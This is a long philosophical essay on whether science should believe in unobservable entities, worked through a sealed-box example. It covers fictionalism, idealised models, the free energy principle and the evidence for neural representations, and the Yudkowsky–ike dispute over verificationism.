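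But a bigger surprise can count against a particular referent. Suppose the tape is joined into a loop, and one day the lamp exactly repeats a 100-second pattern. The switch model never assigns a flash a probability above about 0.813, or darkness one above about 0.72, so it gives this repeat a chance of no more than about one in a billion (0.813 multiplied by itself 100 times). An observer who saw the repeat would have excellent reason to stop believing in the switch, but would still have to work out what to believe in instead, and a loop of tape is only one possible answer.

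### Prediction without theory

Van Fraassen wants scientists to have theories about electrons, even if nobody has to believe them. Machine learning suggests that science might do without the theories too. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, call this "naked prediction". A neural network turns readings into a forecast through many layers of arithmetic, without describing what produced the readings. They thought nobody could say what most of the numbers in the middle layers meant, which was a more common opinion in 2017 than it is now. They ask why science should have theories if good predictions are all it needs.

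They find most of the usual answers unconvincing. Newton's theory lets an astronomer apply the same law of gravity to another solar system straight away, but a network with enough data could predict the planets there too. A theory also describes what is possible and impossible, but someone who only wants predictions may not need to know that. They see a possible exception in systems where tiny differences can abruptly change the behaviour, because computers have to round numbers. They don't regard this argument as final, and it seems weak, because computers also round numbers when they solve a physicist's equations.

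Their own answer is that people value knowing what the world is made of and how it works, whether or not the knowledge is useful. This is a good reason to want more from science than predictions, but it isn't evidence that our theories provide such knowledge, since a false theory can give people the same feeling of understanding.

It may also be unclear what counts as a theory. Hooker and Hooker imagine Newton giving his data on planets and moons to a learning machine. Its inner workings might fill hundreds of pages of numerical relationships, and no human reader would find the law of gravity in them. But a Martian might read those pages as easily as we read Newton's law, and claim to understand gravity perfectly well.

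Their comparison assumes that the network has all the data it needs, and they admit that people still have to choose the task and the inputs. A network trained only on the lamp's record would learn something like the rule without the switch, and would have the same limits. An agnostic can use the switch model to think of new experiments, such as listening for clicks, just as well as a believer can.

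## Can the unobserved things be treated as useful fictions?

An agnostic about the switch leaves open whether it exists. Scientists also rely on things they are sure don't exist. A physicist working out how fast a block will slide down a slope may start with a frictionless slope, though no such slope exists. Fictionalists think people could talk the same way about many things, including electrons, numbers and moral values. On their view, the observer of the sealed box can keep talking about the switch as readers talk about Sherlock Holmes.

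Frank thought that statements about unobserved things are neither true nor false, and some early positivists treated them as shorthand for statements about observations. Fictionalists reject both ideas. For them, "there is a switch in the box" means exactly what it seems to mean, and it is false if the box holds a punched tape. What is unusual is the way the speaker uses the sentence. (Philosophers don't agree on where instrumentalism ends and fictionalism begins. Fine (1998), in *Fictionalism*, calls fictionalism a corollary of instrumentalism, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism* (2007) uses "instrumentalism" as the name for one kind of fictionalism and counts van Fraassen's view as another version.)

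### Speaking inside a story

Perhaps the speaker silently adds "according to the model". This makes the remark about the switch true, but "According to the model, the switch is probably at A" is a claim about the model, and it would stay true even if the model's forecasts were terrible. The observer presumably wanted to say something about the box. The philosopher Richard Joyce makes a related complaint, that someone who reports what happens according to a story is describing the story, not telling it as a storyteller would.

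A children's game in which twigs count as guns suggests a better account. "Bert is carrying a gun" is true in the game when Bert is holding a twig, so a player who hears the sentence learns that the real Bert is holding a twig. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar treatment of numbers, in which someone who says "the number of apples is two" uses a story about numbers to convey that there is an apple, and another apple, and no more. In the same way, anyone who knows the model can learn from "the switch is probably at A" that the lamp has been flashing a lot lately.

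Fictionalism resembles the positivists' translation, but it does not require anyone to keep affirming the sentence after the box is opened. A fictionalist who finds a tape can say that there never was a switch and still use the switch story to make forecasts.

Fictionalism can be a description of how people already talk or a proposal that they should change. As a description, it is plainly right about frictionless slopes. It is much less plausible about electrons, because most physicists seem to mean what they say about them literally. A fictionalist about electrons is therefore proposing that physicists change their attitude to their own claims.

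### Hypotheses and fictions

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger was the first to state fictionalism fully, in *The Philosophy of As-If*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger*, he had written the first part by 1877 but did not publish the book until 1911. It quickly made him famous, and its readers included Einstein, Freud and the chemist Ostwald.

Vaihinger distinguished fictions from hypotheses. A scientist who proposes a hypothesis hopes that it is true and gives it up if the evidence goes against it. Scientists who use a fiction know from the start that it is false, so contrary evidence is no reason to drop it, but it should be dropped once it stops being useful. One of Vaihinger's examples was Adam Smith's economics, which he read as working out what people would do if they acted only from self-interest.

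The distinction is clear, but only someone who already knows which assumptions are false can apply it. Vaihinger classed atoms as fictions because he thought the concept was self-contradictory. By the time his book appeared, Perrin's laboratory had been measuring the Brownian motion of grains for three years, and Ostwald had come to accept that atoms exist.

For the same reason, Vaihinger's distinction gives the observer of the sealed box little help. The observer would have to know that the box contains no switch to call the switch a fiction in Vaihinger's sense. Until someone opens the box, the switch is a hypothesis, which the observer can believe, doubt or have no opinion about. If the box turns out to contain a tape instead, the observer may keep the switch as a fiction, because assuming a switch will still give equally good predictions.

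### Why false mathematics would be safe

Using a false theory seems risky, because false premises can lead to false conclusions. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Hartry Field described a condition under which the risk disappears. Field holds that numbers don't exist, so that "there are prime numbers" is, strictly speaking, false. He thinks scientists may use mathematics anyway because it is conservative:

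If neither the claims in a set N nor a further claim A is about mathematical things, and A follows from N together with mathematics, then A follows from N alone.

Suppose a shelf holds exactly twelve boxes, each box has exactly three lamps, no lamp belongs to two boxes, and there are no other lamps. Multiplication shows that the shelf holds 36 lamps. We could also reach this conclusion without numbers. "There are exactly 36 lamps" would become "there is a lamp, and another lamp", and so on up to 36, "and no others", with a separate clause for each of the 630 pairs to say that its two lamps are different. This conclusion follows from the premises by logic alone, but the proof would be very long. Numbers make it shorter, and if mathematics is conservative, any number-free conclusion they help us draw from number-free premises also follows by logic alone.

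A theory can be true without being conservative, and vice versa. If a shelf holds 36 lamps, "there are at least 30 lamps on the shelf" is true, but it isn't conservative, because it lets us conclude something about lamps that we couldn't conclude from no premises at all. Mathematics contains no claims of this sort. Mathematicians would be very surprised if a theorem about prime numbers determined how many lamps were on a shelf.

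Physics is harder for Field because its laws are stated using numbers. For example, the pull of gravity depends on the square of a distance. Conservativeness helps him here only if he can first state the laws without numbers. He did this for Newton's theory of gravity, using relations among points of space and time, such as one point lying between two others. Critics have asked whether infinitely many points are any easier to believe in than numbers, and David Malament doubted that the method would work for quantum mechanics. Stewart Shapiro added that some claims about the points follow from Field's theory, meaning they are true whenever it is, but can't be proved without more mathematics, so conservativeness holds for what follows from the theory but not for what people can prove from it.

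Even if Field can answer all this, his guarantee does not cover electrons. He himself pointed out that theories of unobserved physical things are not conservative, because we use them to draw conclusions about observable things that do not follow from our other observations. After one flash, the switch model likewise gives a 0.73 chance of another, which does not follow from the first flash alone. If the model is wrong about what is in the box, the forecast may be wrong too. So a fictionalist about the switch needs some other reason to trust the story.

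### Frictionless slopes

Scientific models provide many more examples of fictions. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that an imagined system, such as a frictionless slope, has much in common with a character in a novel. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson explain in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle* that he noted such a system would be an ordinary object in space if it existed. Scientists can also investigate it together, and one may discover a property that another had denied.

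Roman Frigg uses the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe to explain how people can make discoveries about something imaginary. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, it is true that Holmes has a liver, even if Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote this, because readers assume that Holmes has a normal human body. Similarly, if a physicist imagines a block sliding down a frictionless slope of 30 degrees, the laws of mechanics imply that it speeds up by 4.9 metres per second every second. This is true in the model even if nobody has worked it out yet.

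Godfrey-Smith and Frigg hold that the physicist studies the imagined slope and then compares it with a real one. But it is hard to see how a real slope can resemble something that doesn't exist. Adam Toon and Arnon Levy avoid this problem by holding that the physicist imagines that the real slope has no friction, much as children imagine that a real sofa is a ship. Their account has trouble with models of things that never existed, such as the nineteenth-century models of the ether as an elastic solid, because there was no ether to imagine anything about. On either account, a physicist can use the frictionless model while believing that the real slope exists and has friction.

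### Why do fictions succeed?

Realists argue that a theory's success would be a miracle if nothing like the things it describes existed. A fictionalist therefore owes some explanation of why a false story gives true predictions. For the frictionless slope, mechanics supplies one. The block's real acceleration is:

g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

Here g is the acceleration of a falling body, about 9.8 metres per second every second, θ is the angle of the slope, and μ measures the friction between the block and the slope. The model without friction leaves out the second term, so its answer is too high. The missing term is μ/tan θ as a fraction of the model's answer. On a slope of 30 degrees with very slippery surfaces, where μ might be 0.02, the model gives 4.9 and the true value is about 4.7. If the surfaces are wooden and μ is 0.5, the true value is below 0.7, and the model's answer is more than seven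 times that. If μ is above about 0.58, a block placed at rest on this slope doesn't slide.

So the idealised model succeeds when what it leaves out makes little difference, and we can calculate in advance when that will be. Even a large omission can make little difference. Engineers can treat water as continuous and ignore the nearly 10²⁵ molecules in a glass of it because the molecules' individual motions average out. The philosopher Michael Weisberg calls a simplification "Galilean idealisation" when it makes a problem solvable and scientists hope to remove it later.

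This is a good answer, but it doesn't support fictionalism about electrons. We explained the frictionless model's success by appealing to a slope, a block, gravity and a small amount of friction, all of them real. Kirchhoff and colleagues make a similar point, citing Psillos, who says that most models make mixed claims. Galileo's models of moving bodies included frictionless planes as well as projectiles and the Earth, but he believed only in the last two. The success of these models is a reason to disbelieve in projectiles only if one ignores this difference.

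To treat electrons the same way, a fictionalist would have to say what is there instead, and why pretending that it consists of electrons makes so little difference. We can do this for the sealed box once somebody has found the tape, because the holes in the tape produce flashes with the same statistics as a switch. Before then, a fictionalist who denies that there is a switch can't explain why the model succeeds. An agnostic does better here, because they haven't ruled out the switch and so don't have to explain how the model succeeds without one.

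### A model inside the brain

The physicist's symbols for the slope are ink on paper, and nobody doubts that they exist. But when cognitive scientists claim that the brain contains a world model, the symbols themselves may be a fiction.

The claim belongs to a theory called predictive processing. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, illustrate it with someone who wakes in the night and sees a sinister figure in the corner of the bedroom. The person turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. According to the theory, the brain first adopted the hypothesis of an intruder because it explained the dim signals from the eyes. With the light on, that hypothesis led to wrong predictions about what the eyes would register, so the brain replaced it with the hypothesis of clothes on a chair.

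The brain is supposed to do this with a stack of models. Those near the bottom predict which sense receptors will respond in the next moment, while those near the top deal with slow changes, such as how a friend's temperament alters after the birth of a child. Each model sends predictions to the level below and receives back the error, the difference between the prediction and what occurred there. It corrects itself as far as it can and passes any remaining error upwards. The brain can also reduce errors by acting to make what the senses register match the prediction.

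All this requires a generative model, which Friston defines in *The Physics of ‘As If’* as a probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. It consists of a prior, which gives the probability of each hidden cause, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation if that cause is present. In the observer's model of the sealed box, the prior is 0.5 for each position of the switch, and the likelihood of a flash is 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the switch's position.

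After a flash, Bayes' rule says how probable A is, but using the rule means adding up the probability of a flash over every possible hidden cause. With two positions this takes a moment. For a brain in an ordinary room there are far too many possible causes. Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist, therefore uses a substitute that physicists and computer scientists had already developed, called variational free energy. If q is the current guess that the switch is at A, the free energy after a flash is:

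F = q ln(q/0.45) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.10)

Here 0.45 is the probability that the switch is at A and the lamp flashes, and 0.10 is the probability that the switch is at B and the lamp flashes. A few values show how F depends on the guess.

| Guess that the switch is at A | Free energy after a flash |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 |

F is lowest at 0.82, the same probability that Bayes' rule gives. A system could therefore start with any guess, keep changing it in whichever direction lowers F, and end up with the right probability without applying the rule. The lowest value of F is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60, which Friston calls the "surprise" of a flash. Less probable observations have higher surprise.

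Friston's free energy principle extends this to everything alive. Living things stay within a narrow range of states. People keep their body temperature near 36.5 °C, for example, and a fish out of water is in a highly surprising state for a fish. An organism also has a boundary, known mathematically as a Markov blanket. The outside affects the organism's interior only through its senses, and the interior affects the outside only through its actions. Friston argues that anything with these features will behave as if its internal states were lowering free energy, and so as if they were inferring the causes of what it senses.

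### Whose model is it?

On the realist reading, the brain physically contains a generative model and uses it. Williams (2018) defends this view in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine* and traces it to Craik. He thinks networks of neurons share an abstract structure with the networks of causes in the body and the world, and that people perceive and act successfully to the extent that the match is accurate. Pain and Mann accept this account for the models themselves, but they prefer Millikan's theory for the signals that pass between levels. On that theory, a signal's content depends on its function.

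On the other reading, the model belongs to the scientist. An astronomer uses equations to predict where Mars will be, but Mars doesn't contain the equations or solve them. van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues that the same is true of organisms. They behave in ways that keep them alive, and the generative model is the scientist's way of describing the statistics of that behaviour. Manuel Baltieri and colleagues showed in 2020 that Friston's mathematics also applies to the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that rise as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. One can describe the governor as inferring the engine's speed from a generative model, but few people would think it contains one.

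A fictionalist can accept this reading and still keep the vocabulary. Mark Sprevak explored the idea in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013). Philosophers have not explained in physical terms what gives a brain state its content, and cognitive scientists would lose a great deal if they stopped talking about representations. If representations are only a useful fiction, nobody has to explain how they get their content, and scientists can carry on as before.

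Sprevak found two serious objections to fictionalism. One is that fictional representations can't do the explaining that cognitive science requires. A fictional model of the bedroom cannot make a real hand reach for the light, just as Sherlock Holmes cannot catch a real thief. The fictionalist can reply that the neurons' physical activity moves the hand, and that the story about predictions only helps scientists to keep track of that activity. But the fictionalist must then explain why this story works so well when others don't, and a realist has a ready answer. Sprevak also argued that fictionalism does not escape the problem of content. One reason to suspect this is that a fiction needs people who understand it, and understanding a story seems to involve representing what happens in it.

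Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, look for a position between these readings and call it "organism-centered fictionalism". They begin with Egan's view that a brain state's real content is mathematical, and that anything further, such as "there is an edge on the left", is a gloss that scientists add for convenience. But they think that under the free energy principle, an organism's internal states can carry content about the outside world without a scientist's gloss. This is because, given the state of the organism's boundary, its average internal state corresponds to one particular probability distribution over states of the outside world. This applies to all the organism's internal states, so they prefer to speak of "phenotypic" representations rather than neural ones.

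Ramstead and colleagues also hold that the hidden causes in a generative model "need not reflect the existence of anything in reality". In the bedroom example, Sprevak would say that the brain's symbol for the intruder may be a fiction, whereas they say that there may be no intruder, which nobody disputes. They have more difficulty explaining what makes the first hypothesis a mistake. They concede that their mathematics measures how closely things vary together, and that critics think this is not enough for misrepresentation. Skin darkens with exposure to the sun, for example, but it doesn't represent the sun or make mistakes about it. They suggest that high free energy marks a hypothesis that fits the sensory data badly, but the hypothesis of an intruder fitted the dim signals very well and was still false.

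### The charge of a literalist fallacy

Several writers have argued for instrumentalism about the free energy principle on the grounds that organisms do not literally do what its mathematics describes. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this the literalist fallacy. These writers assume that a realist must take a model to be literally true, so when they find that the model distorts its subject, they conclude that realism is wrong. But realists claim only that good models are approximately true in the respects that matter. For example, a model that leaves out friction can still describe a real slope.

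Kirchhoff and colleagues find the same mistake in four debates. Organisms don't calculate variational free energy, but scientists can still use it to learn how organisms keep surprising states rare. Brains probably don't work through Bayes' rule either. Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher who defends predictive processing, answers that a brain is literally doing approximate inference if its states come close to those that following the rule exactly would produce. A third debate is about whether the states of living things average out over time as the mathematics requires. Kirchhoff and colleagues think it is enough that they roughly do, as body temperature does.

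The remaining debate is about Markov blankets. Judea Pearl introduced them as a tool for working out which variables in a statistical model are relevant to which others. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston's followers treat this tool as a real boundary, like the edge of a cell, and that the mathematics alone does not justify the step. In reply, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff distinguish the realist, who thinks the blanket represents a real boundary, from the literalist, who thinks the organism possesses a Markov blanket. However, according to Colombo (2022), in *Nothing but a useful tool?*, Bruineberg and colleagues had already treated literalism and realism as separate positions and criticised both.

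Kirchhoff and colleagues are right that the lack of a literal match does not establish instrumentalism. They claim only that realism remains tenable, which is all this argument can show. But the realism they defend is weaker than Williams's. They agree with van Es that the generative model is "merely a scientific construct" that captures real statistical relations, but unlike van Es, they add that the construct resembles what it describes. One can be a realist in this sense about the equations for Mars, since Mars moves very nearly as they describe, without thinking that the equations are inside Mars. So even where the charge of literalism is correct, it leaves open whether the brain contains a model.

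Friston now says that "as if" expresses a mathematical equivalence. The Moon moves exactly as if it were a sphere with only a position and a velocity, and an astronomer needs no more detail, although someone landing there needs to know about the craters. He thinks neural activity can likewise be described exactly, at a suitable scale, as inference. Michael Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, answers that the description of the Moon is exact only in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the free energy principle to Galileo's law that a ball rolling into a U-shaped hollow climbs to its starting height on the other side, which no real ball quite does because of friction and air resistance. But even an exact equivalence would not settle who has the model, since the same activity could be described either as inference or in terms of neurons alone.

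### What would tell the readings apart?

The free energy principle cannot settle whether brains contain models. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe its mathematical core as a set of truisms, which would hold either way. Evidence has to come from more specific theories about how brains work.

A good fit between a generative model and brain recordings is also weak evidence that the brain itself has the model. In a study that Kirchhoff and colleagues cite, Thomas Parr and others recorded brain activity and eye movements while people crossed out dots on a screen. Connections between two networks involved in attention changed during the task. The researchers found this consistent with the connections encoding beliefs about what the person would see by looking elsewhere. We would expect the same result if only the scientists had the model, because a useful model of the brain should fit recordings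 of it.

The repairer who held the switch at A suggests a better test, which is to change the conditions. A model of the switch still works at once, but a rule for the lamp has to be learned again. In an experiment that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food at the end. When food appeared, they needed only about a day to do as well as rats that had found food there all along. They had evidently learned the layout before they had any use for it and stored it internally.

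Behaviour alone does not show what physically stores the information behind it, so the realist also needs to find that store. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fire when the animal is at a particular place. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that when a rat paused at a choice point, cells for places further along sometimes fired in order, first down one path and then down the other, as if the rat were travelling along them. This looks like Craik's idea of trying out an action on an internal model, but the correlation does not show that the rat uses the activity to choose.

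Interventions are stronger evidence. In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues reported training mice to expect a reward at one place in a virtual corridor, then using light to switch on some of the cells that normally fired there. The mice became more likely to lick for the reward in the wrong part of the corridor. They behaved as if they were somewhere else, as we should expect if the activity stands for a place and the animal relies on it. This result is hard to explain if the map is only the experimenters' way of describing the data. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, denies that scientists have observed representations. That seems right, since the experimenters observe cells and licking, but scientists accepted atoms on similarly indirect evidence.

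These experiments support the claim that the brain has a map of places, but predictive processing claims more than that. To support the rest, neuroscientists would need to find separate carriers for predictions and errors, and show that each has its own effect. For example, if they blocked the signals that carry predictions down to a lower level, an expected sight should produce as much error there as an unexpected one. They might also try to change the brain's prior without changing its likelihood, just as the observer can change the probability that the switch is at A without changing the probability of a flash at A. Researchers already make such changes inside artificial networks. If no part of the brain could be altered in this way, the division into prior and likelihood would probably be a feature of the scientist's description rather than of the brain, even if that description made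 excellent predictions.

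## Does it make sense to say that something forever unobservable exists?

A repairer can open the sealed box, and astronomers could point a telescope where Neptune should be, but we will never be able to check some things this way. According to current cosmology, the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so light that leaves a galaxy today will never reach us if the galaxy is more than about 17 billion light-years away. We still see many such galaxies by light they gave off long ago, but nothing that happens in them from now on can affect us. Most people would say that these galaxies continue to exist, but some philosophers doubt that this claim means anything.

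### A photon sent into the void

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon, a particle of light, towards one of the great voids between clusters of galaxies, where he expects it to hit nothing. He can't chase it, because it travels at the speed of light. Eventually even aliens who caught it could not bring him the news, because the space between them and him would be growing too fast. He asks whether the photon vanishes at the moment when it can no longer affect him, and argues that it doesn't:

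1. Observations support a few simple laws about how light and matter behave everywhere.
2. Those laws imply that a photon crossing empty space keeps going.
3. For the photon to vanish, there would have to be a further law that removes particles once they can no longer affect us.
4. No observation supports this further law, so we should believe that the photon continues.

Yudkowsky adds that a vanishing photon would violate the conservation of energy. This argument needs qualifying, because light loses energy as space expands, but no known law makes a photon disappear from empty space.

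### Counting laws instead of things

Occam's razor, the rule against multiplying entities beyond necessity, would have repeatedly misled people if they had applied it by counting things, because the universe has kept turning out to be bigger than they thought. Yudkowsky recalls reading that somebody once used the razor against the idea that the Milky Way consists of countless stars, though he could not find the source. Counting things would also favour the view that the photon vanishes, since a universe without it contains one thing fewer.

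Modern versions of the razor instead measure the length of a hypothesis's description. In Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, each hypothesis is a computer program that generates observations. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Programs that contradict the observations drop out, and the forecast is a weighted average over the rest. Longer code lowers a program's weight, but using more memory does not. The code for a universe only has to specify how particles behave, so the same code can serve for one galaxy or a billion.

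Yudkowsky gives the example of equations that fit into a file of 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ files of that length, or about 10³⁰, so the equations start with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and need roughly 100 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds. If the equations correctly predict a result that their rivals would have predicted only one time in 1,000, that success provides about ten bits of evidence, so ten independent successes would be roughly enough. Adding more galaxies that obey the same equations doesn't lengthen the file, so it requires no further evidence. But if a model's predictions depend on exactly where every particle started, its file has to list those positions, and extra particles make it longer.

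Making the photon vanish does lengthen the file. The program needs an instruction that works out when a particle can no longer affect us and then deletes it. If this takes 20 bits, the longer program starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. Both programs predict the same observations, so the ratio never changes. (The figure depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which distant particles disappear by default, so the argument assumes that nobody has rigged the language.)

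Physicists reason in a similar way without doing the arithmetic. In *Beyond Falsifiability*, Carroll (2018) compares Einstein's general relativity with a theory that adds one clause, that gravity will begin to repel in 2100. Every observation so far supports both theories equally, but no sensible scientist finds them equally credible. Unlike a law about vanishing photons, which can never be tested, the clause about 2100 will eventually be tested.

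### Implied and additional invisibles

Yudkowsky argues that we can believe in a photon that nobody can ever detect without being free to believe in any invisible thing we like. He distinguishes the "implied invisible" from the "additional invisible". An implied invisible follows from laws that we have tested on things we can see. Someone who is 99% sure that these laws hold and that the photon's path is clear should be at least 99% sure that the photon is still travelling, and needs no separate evidence about it.

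An additional invisible is something we would have to believe in separately, such as a monster that eats the photon. A speck of dust that the photon hits is another example, if someone believes in that particular collision without any reason. The collision breaks no laws, so we can leave it at its small initial probability, but we have no grounds for raising that probability.

Suppose someone opens the sealed box, finds a switch, closes the lid and sends the box past the point of no return. The switch is then an implied invisible, because sending the box away doesn't make its contents vanish. If nobody looked inside first, the observer is as unsure about the switch as before the launch. Yudkowsky's argument justifies extending a belief to places where we can't check it, but it gives no reason to adopt the belief in the first place.

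Many anti-realists could therefore accept part of it. Van Fraassen counts a switch as observable wherever it is, so an agnostic who follows him must believe in the distant switch if the accepted theory implies that it exists. The same agnostic can withhold belief in the photon, but would also have withheld it while the photon was still in the laboratory.

### The verificationist's answer

Verificationism is the view that a claim has no meaning if it makes no difference to expected experience. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, hoped to use it to get rid of metaphysics, but they never agreed on an exact version. In 1936 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer proposed that a factual claim is meaningful if, together with other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply by themselves. Ayer later admitted that any claim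 passes this test. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" passes because, together with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white", it implies "this is white".

*This Territory Does Not Exist* (2020), by the LessWrong writer ike, defends a narrower version that exempts mathematics and covers only claims about what "really exists". Ike agrees that it would be silly to think the photon vanishes. But adding "and the photon really exists" to a model that already contains a photon changes none of its forecasts, and ike argues that nobody has explained what the addition means without referring to forecasts.

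Ike's first example is a world with no causal connection to ours. Someone could describe its physics, tell stories about its inhabitants and then add that it really exists, but it is unclear what we would learn from that last remark. Ike thinks the same is true of our own world. Like shminux, ike would keep physics as a model of what to expect, without claiming that the world it describes is real. In everyday speech, ike is happy to say that electrons exist, as shorthand for expecting what a model with electrons predicts.

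Yudkowsky thinks we should believe that certain simple equations describe the universe. Ike uses Yudkowsky's razor against this belief, arguing that "these equations describe the universe" is a more complicated claim than "these equations describe my expectations", and that the extra part predicts nothing. In Yudkowsky's terms, the reality of everything in the model would be an additional invisible. Ike also denies that simplicity is evidence about the world. Chemists can record their results more briefly by talking about atoms, but ike thinks a simpler map implies nothing about the territory.

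Solomonoff induction gives ike some support, because it predicts by averaging over programs and never selects one as the true one. The program that deletes the photon stays in the average forever, with a tiny weight, alongside the program that keeps it. As ike points out, if we read the whole average as a list of what exists, it contains far more than almost anybody believes in. Yudkowsky can treat each weight as the probability that a program describes the world, which makes the photon's survival about a million times more likely than its deletion. That is a reasonable way to use the weights, but the forecasts would be the same without it.

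However, ike also relies on a preference for simple models, which it justifies by their past success in prediction. If this success is a reason to trust the laws about tomorrow's photons, which nobody has observed yet either, it is not obvious why we should not also trust them about photons that are out of reach. Ike can reply only that claims about tomorrow's photons have meaning because they affect what we expect, and that claims about unreachable photons have none, so the dispute depends on ike's account of meaning.

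Several readers objected that this account refutes itself, because "claims that don't affect expectations are meaningless" doesn't affect anyone's expectations. Ike replied that it is a definition of meaning, not a claim about what exists, so the rule doesn't apply to it. This avoids the contradiction, but others can still prefer a different definition. We ordinarily think people understand a claim if they can explain it, draw conclusions from it and disagree about it, and Yudkowsky's readers can do all of this with his claim about the photon.

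### The argument from the multiverse

In a follow-up, *The Short Case for Verificationism*, ike offers an argument that does not start from a definition of meaning tied to experience. It uses the physicist Max Tegmark's idea of a "level IV" multiverse, in which every consistent mathematical structure exists as a world:

1. The level IV multiverse is possible.
2. If it is possible, we cannot know that we are not in it.
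3. If we are in it, claims about what exists in our world are meaningless, because we exist at once in worlds where they are true and in worlds where they are false.
4. We therefore cannot know that such claims are meaningful.

Ike considers the premises meaningless too, since they are about what exists. The argument is aimed at realists, who have to accept the conclusion if they accept the premises. If they instead reject a premise as meaningless, they have already conceded ike's point.

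A realist can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the third premise. Suppose two observers with identical memories sit in front of identical-looking boxes in different worlds, one containing a switch and the other a tape. If the observers are two people, "there is a switch in this box" is true when the first says it and false when the second does. Both make a meaningful claim, even though neither knows which world they are in. Ike's premise requires them to be one person living in both worlds, which one of Ike's critics pointed out is a disputable view of personal identity.

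The conclusion also implies, at most, that we cannot know verificationism to be false. A realist can accept that and still consider verificationism very improbable. Ike replied that the argument doesn't involve probability. That is true, but it also means the argument can't show that verificationism is likely.

### Cakes, other people and a ship

Yudkowsky thinks an untestable claim gets its meaning from concepts we already connect with experience. In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), he considers the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake. Nobody will ever be able to test this, but we know what cakes are, what the Sun is, and what it means for one thing to be inside another. He concludes that the claim is meaningful and false. Many logical positivists would have agreed, because they accepted that claims built from testable parts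 could be meaningful.

Ike answers that the Sun's hot gas belongs to our map, and that another map could make the same predictions without it. That may be true, just as the rule for the lamp leaves out the switch. But Craig's method can remove the word "Moon" from astronomy, and it would still be meaningful to say that the Moon exists.

A critic of ike's objected that physicists discuss how to detect a new particle before they know whether anyone can, so on ike's view they might talk for years without knowing whether they were making sense. Wolfgang Pauli was in this position in 1930, when he proposed the neutrino and feared that nobody would ever detect it, though physicists did in 1956. Ike replied that they would be discussing whether two models make different predictions, which is a mathematical question. This is a good answer for the neutrino, but it doesn't help with the cake, because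 we understand the claim about the cake without first looking for a prediction that might test it.

Ike's view also applies to much more than distant photons. Ike considers it meaningless to ask whether other people have inner experiences, because the answer makes no difference to what ike expects to see or hear. When a reader asked about someone who rolls a six and then erases the memory of it, ike accepted that "it was a six" would become meaningless, because it would no longer matter to any prediction. But ike trusts simple models because they have worked in the past. If claims about the past are only claims about what to expect next, it is hard to say why remembering past success should justify trusting a model.

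Yudkowsky's other example is a spaceship that travels at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a distant cluster of galaxies. By the time it arrives, the colonists will be too far away ever to send a message back. He asks whether it would be worth launching the ship purely for the sake of the people who will live there. If "they will exist" has no meaning, it is hard to see how anyone could launch it for their sake. Ike calls this a tough question, but says that helping people nearby raises the same difficulty, since their experiences are just as unobservable, and that altruism is hard to justify on any view.

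The comparison with people nearby is fair, but it makes verificationism harder to accept. Suppose an engineer discovers before launch that the ship's air supply will fail a year after the ship has passed out of reach. Nobody at home will ever notice whether she repaired it, but she still seems to have an excellent reason to repair it, because otherwise the passengers will suffocate. This does not prove that claims about the passengers are meaningful, since people can care about things that turn out to be confused. But Ike needs to explain why such a clear reason is confused, and offers only the suspicion that "it all adds up to normality".

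### Following causes out of reach

Yudkowsky wanted a rule that would exclude meaningless claims without excluding any that might be true. A rule that a claim must make a difference to the senses would exclude the ship. A rule that some arrangement of atoms must be able to make the claim true would exclude quantum mechanics, which no arrangement of atoms could make true. In *The Fabric of Real Things* he proposes instead that a claim must be about things we can find "by tracing out causal links" from ourselves.

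The links can lead backwards or forwards. Someone who watched the ship leave can trace what they saw back to the shipyard that built the ship, and then forward from the shipyard to the ship and its journey out of reach. They have never seen the last part of the chain, but they know the general law it follows because they have seen many other objects persist.

This criterion does not make it meaningful to call ike's disconnected world real, because no causal chain leads from our world to that one. Yudkowsky can therefore agree with ike about the disconnected world and still disagree about the photon.

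*Causal Reference* (2012) applies the idea to symbols. Suppose someone feels warmth and sees brightness only at some times, and explains this with a latent variable called "Sun" that can be 1 or 0. Yudkowsky argues that the variable stands for the Sun, rather than an anteater in Venezuela, because the person's model treats "Sun" as the cause of the brightness and the Sun is the actual cause. The value 1 stands for the Sun being in the sky because that is when brightness is likely. This is a causal theory of reference in which general laws can extend the causal chain to things the speaker will never encounter.

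Yudkowsky also describes a case that the criterion excludes. Suppose our world is a computer simulation, and the programmer has added two hidden variables that change whenever Yudkowsky sneezes. One switches to its second value and the other to its first, and neither ever affects anything. If Yudkowsky happens to wonder whether some variable becomes 1 when he sneezes, nothing connects his thought with one of these variables rather than the other. His sneezes do cause the changes, but he can't trace that link because he has never observed one of its kind.

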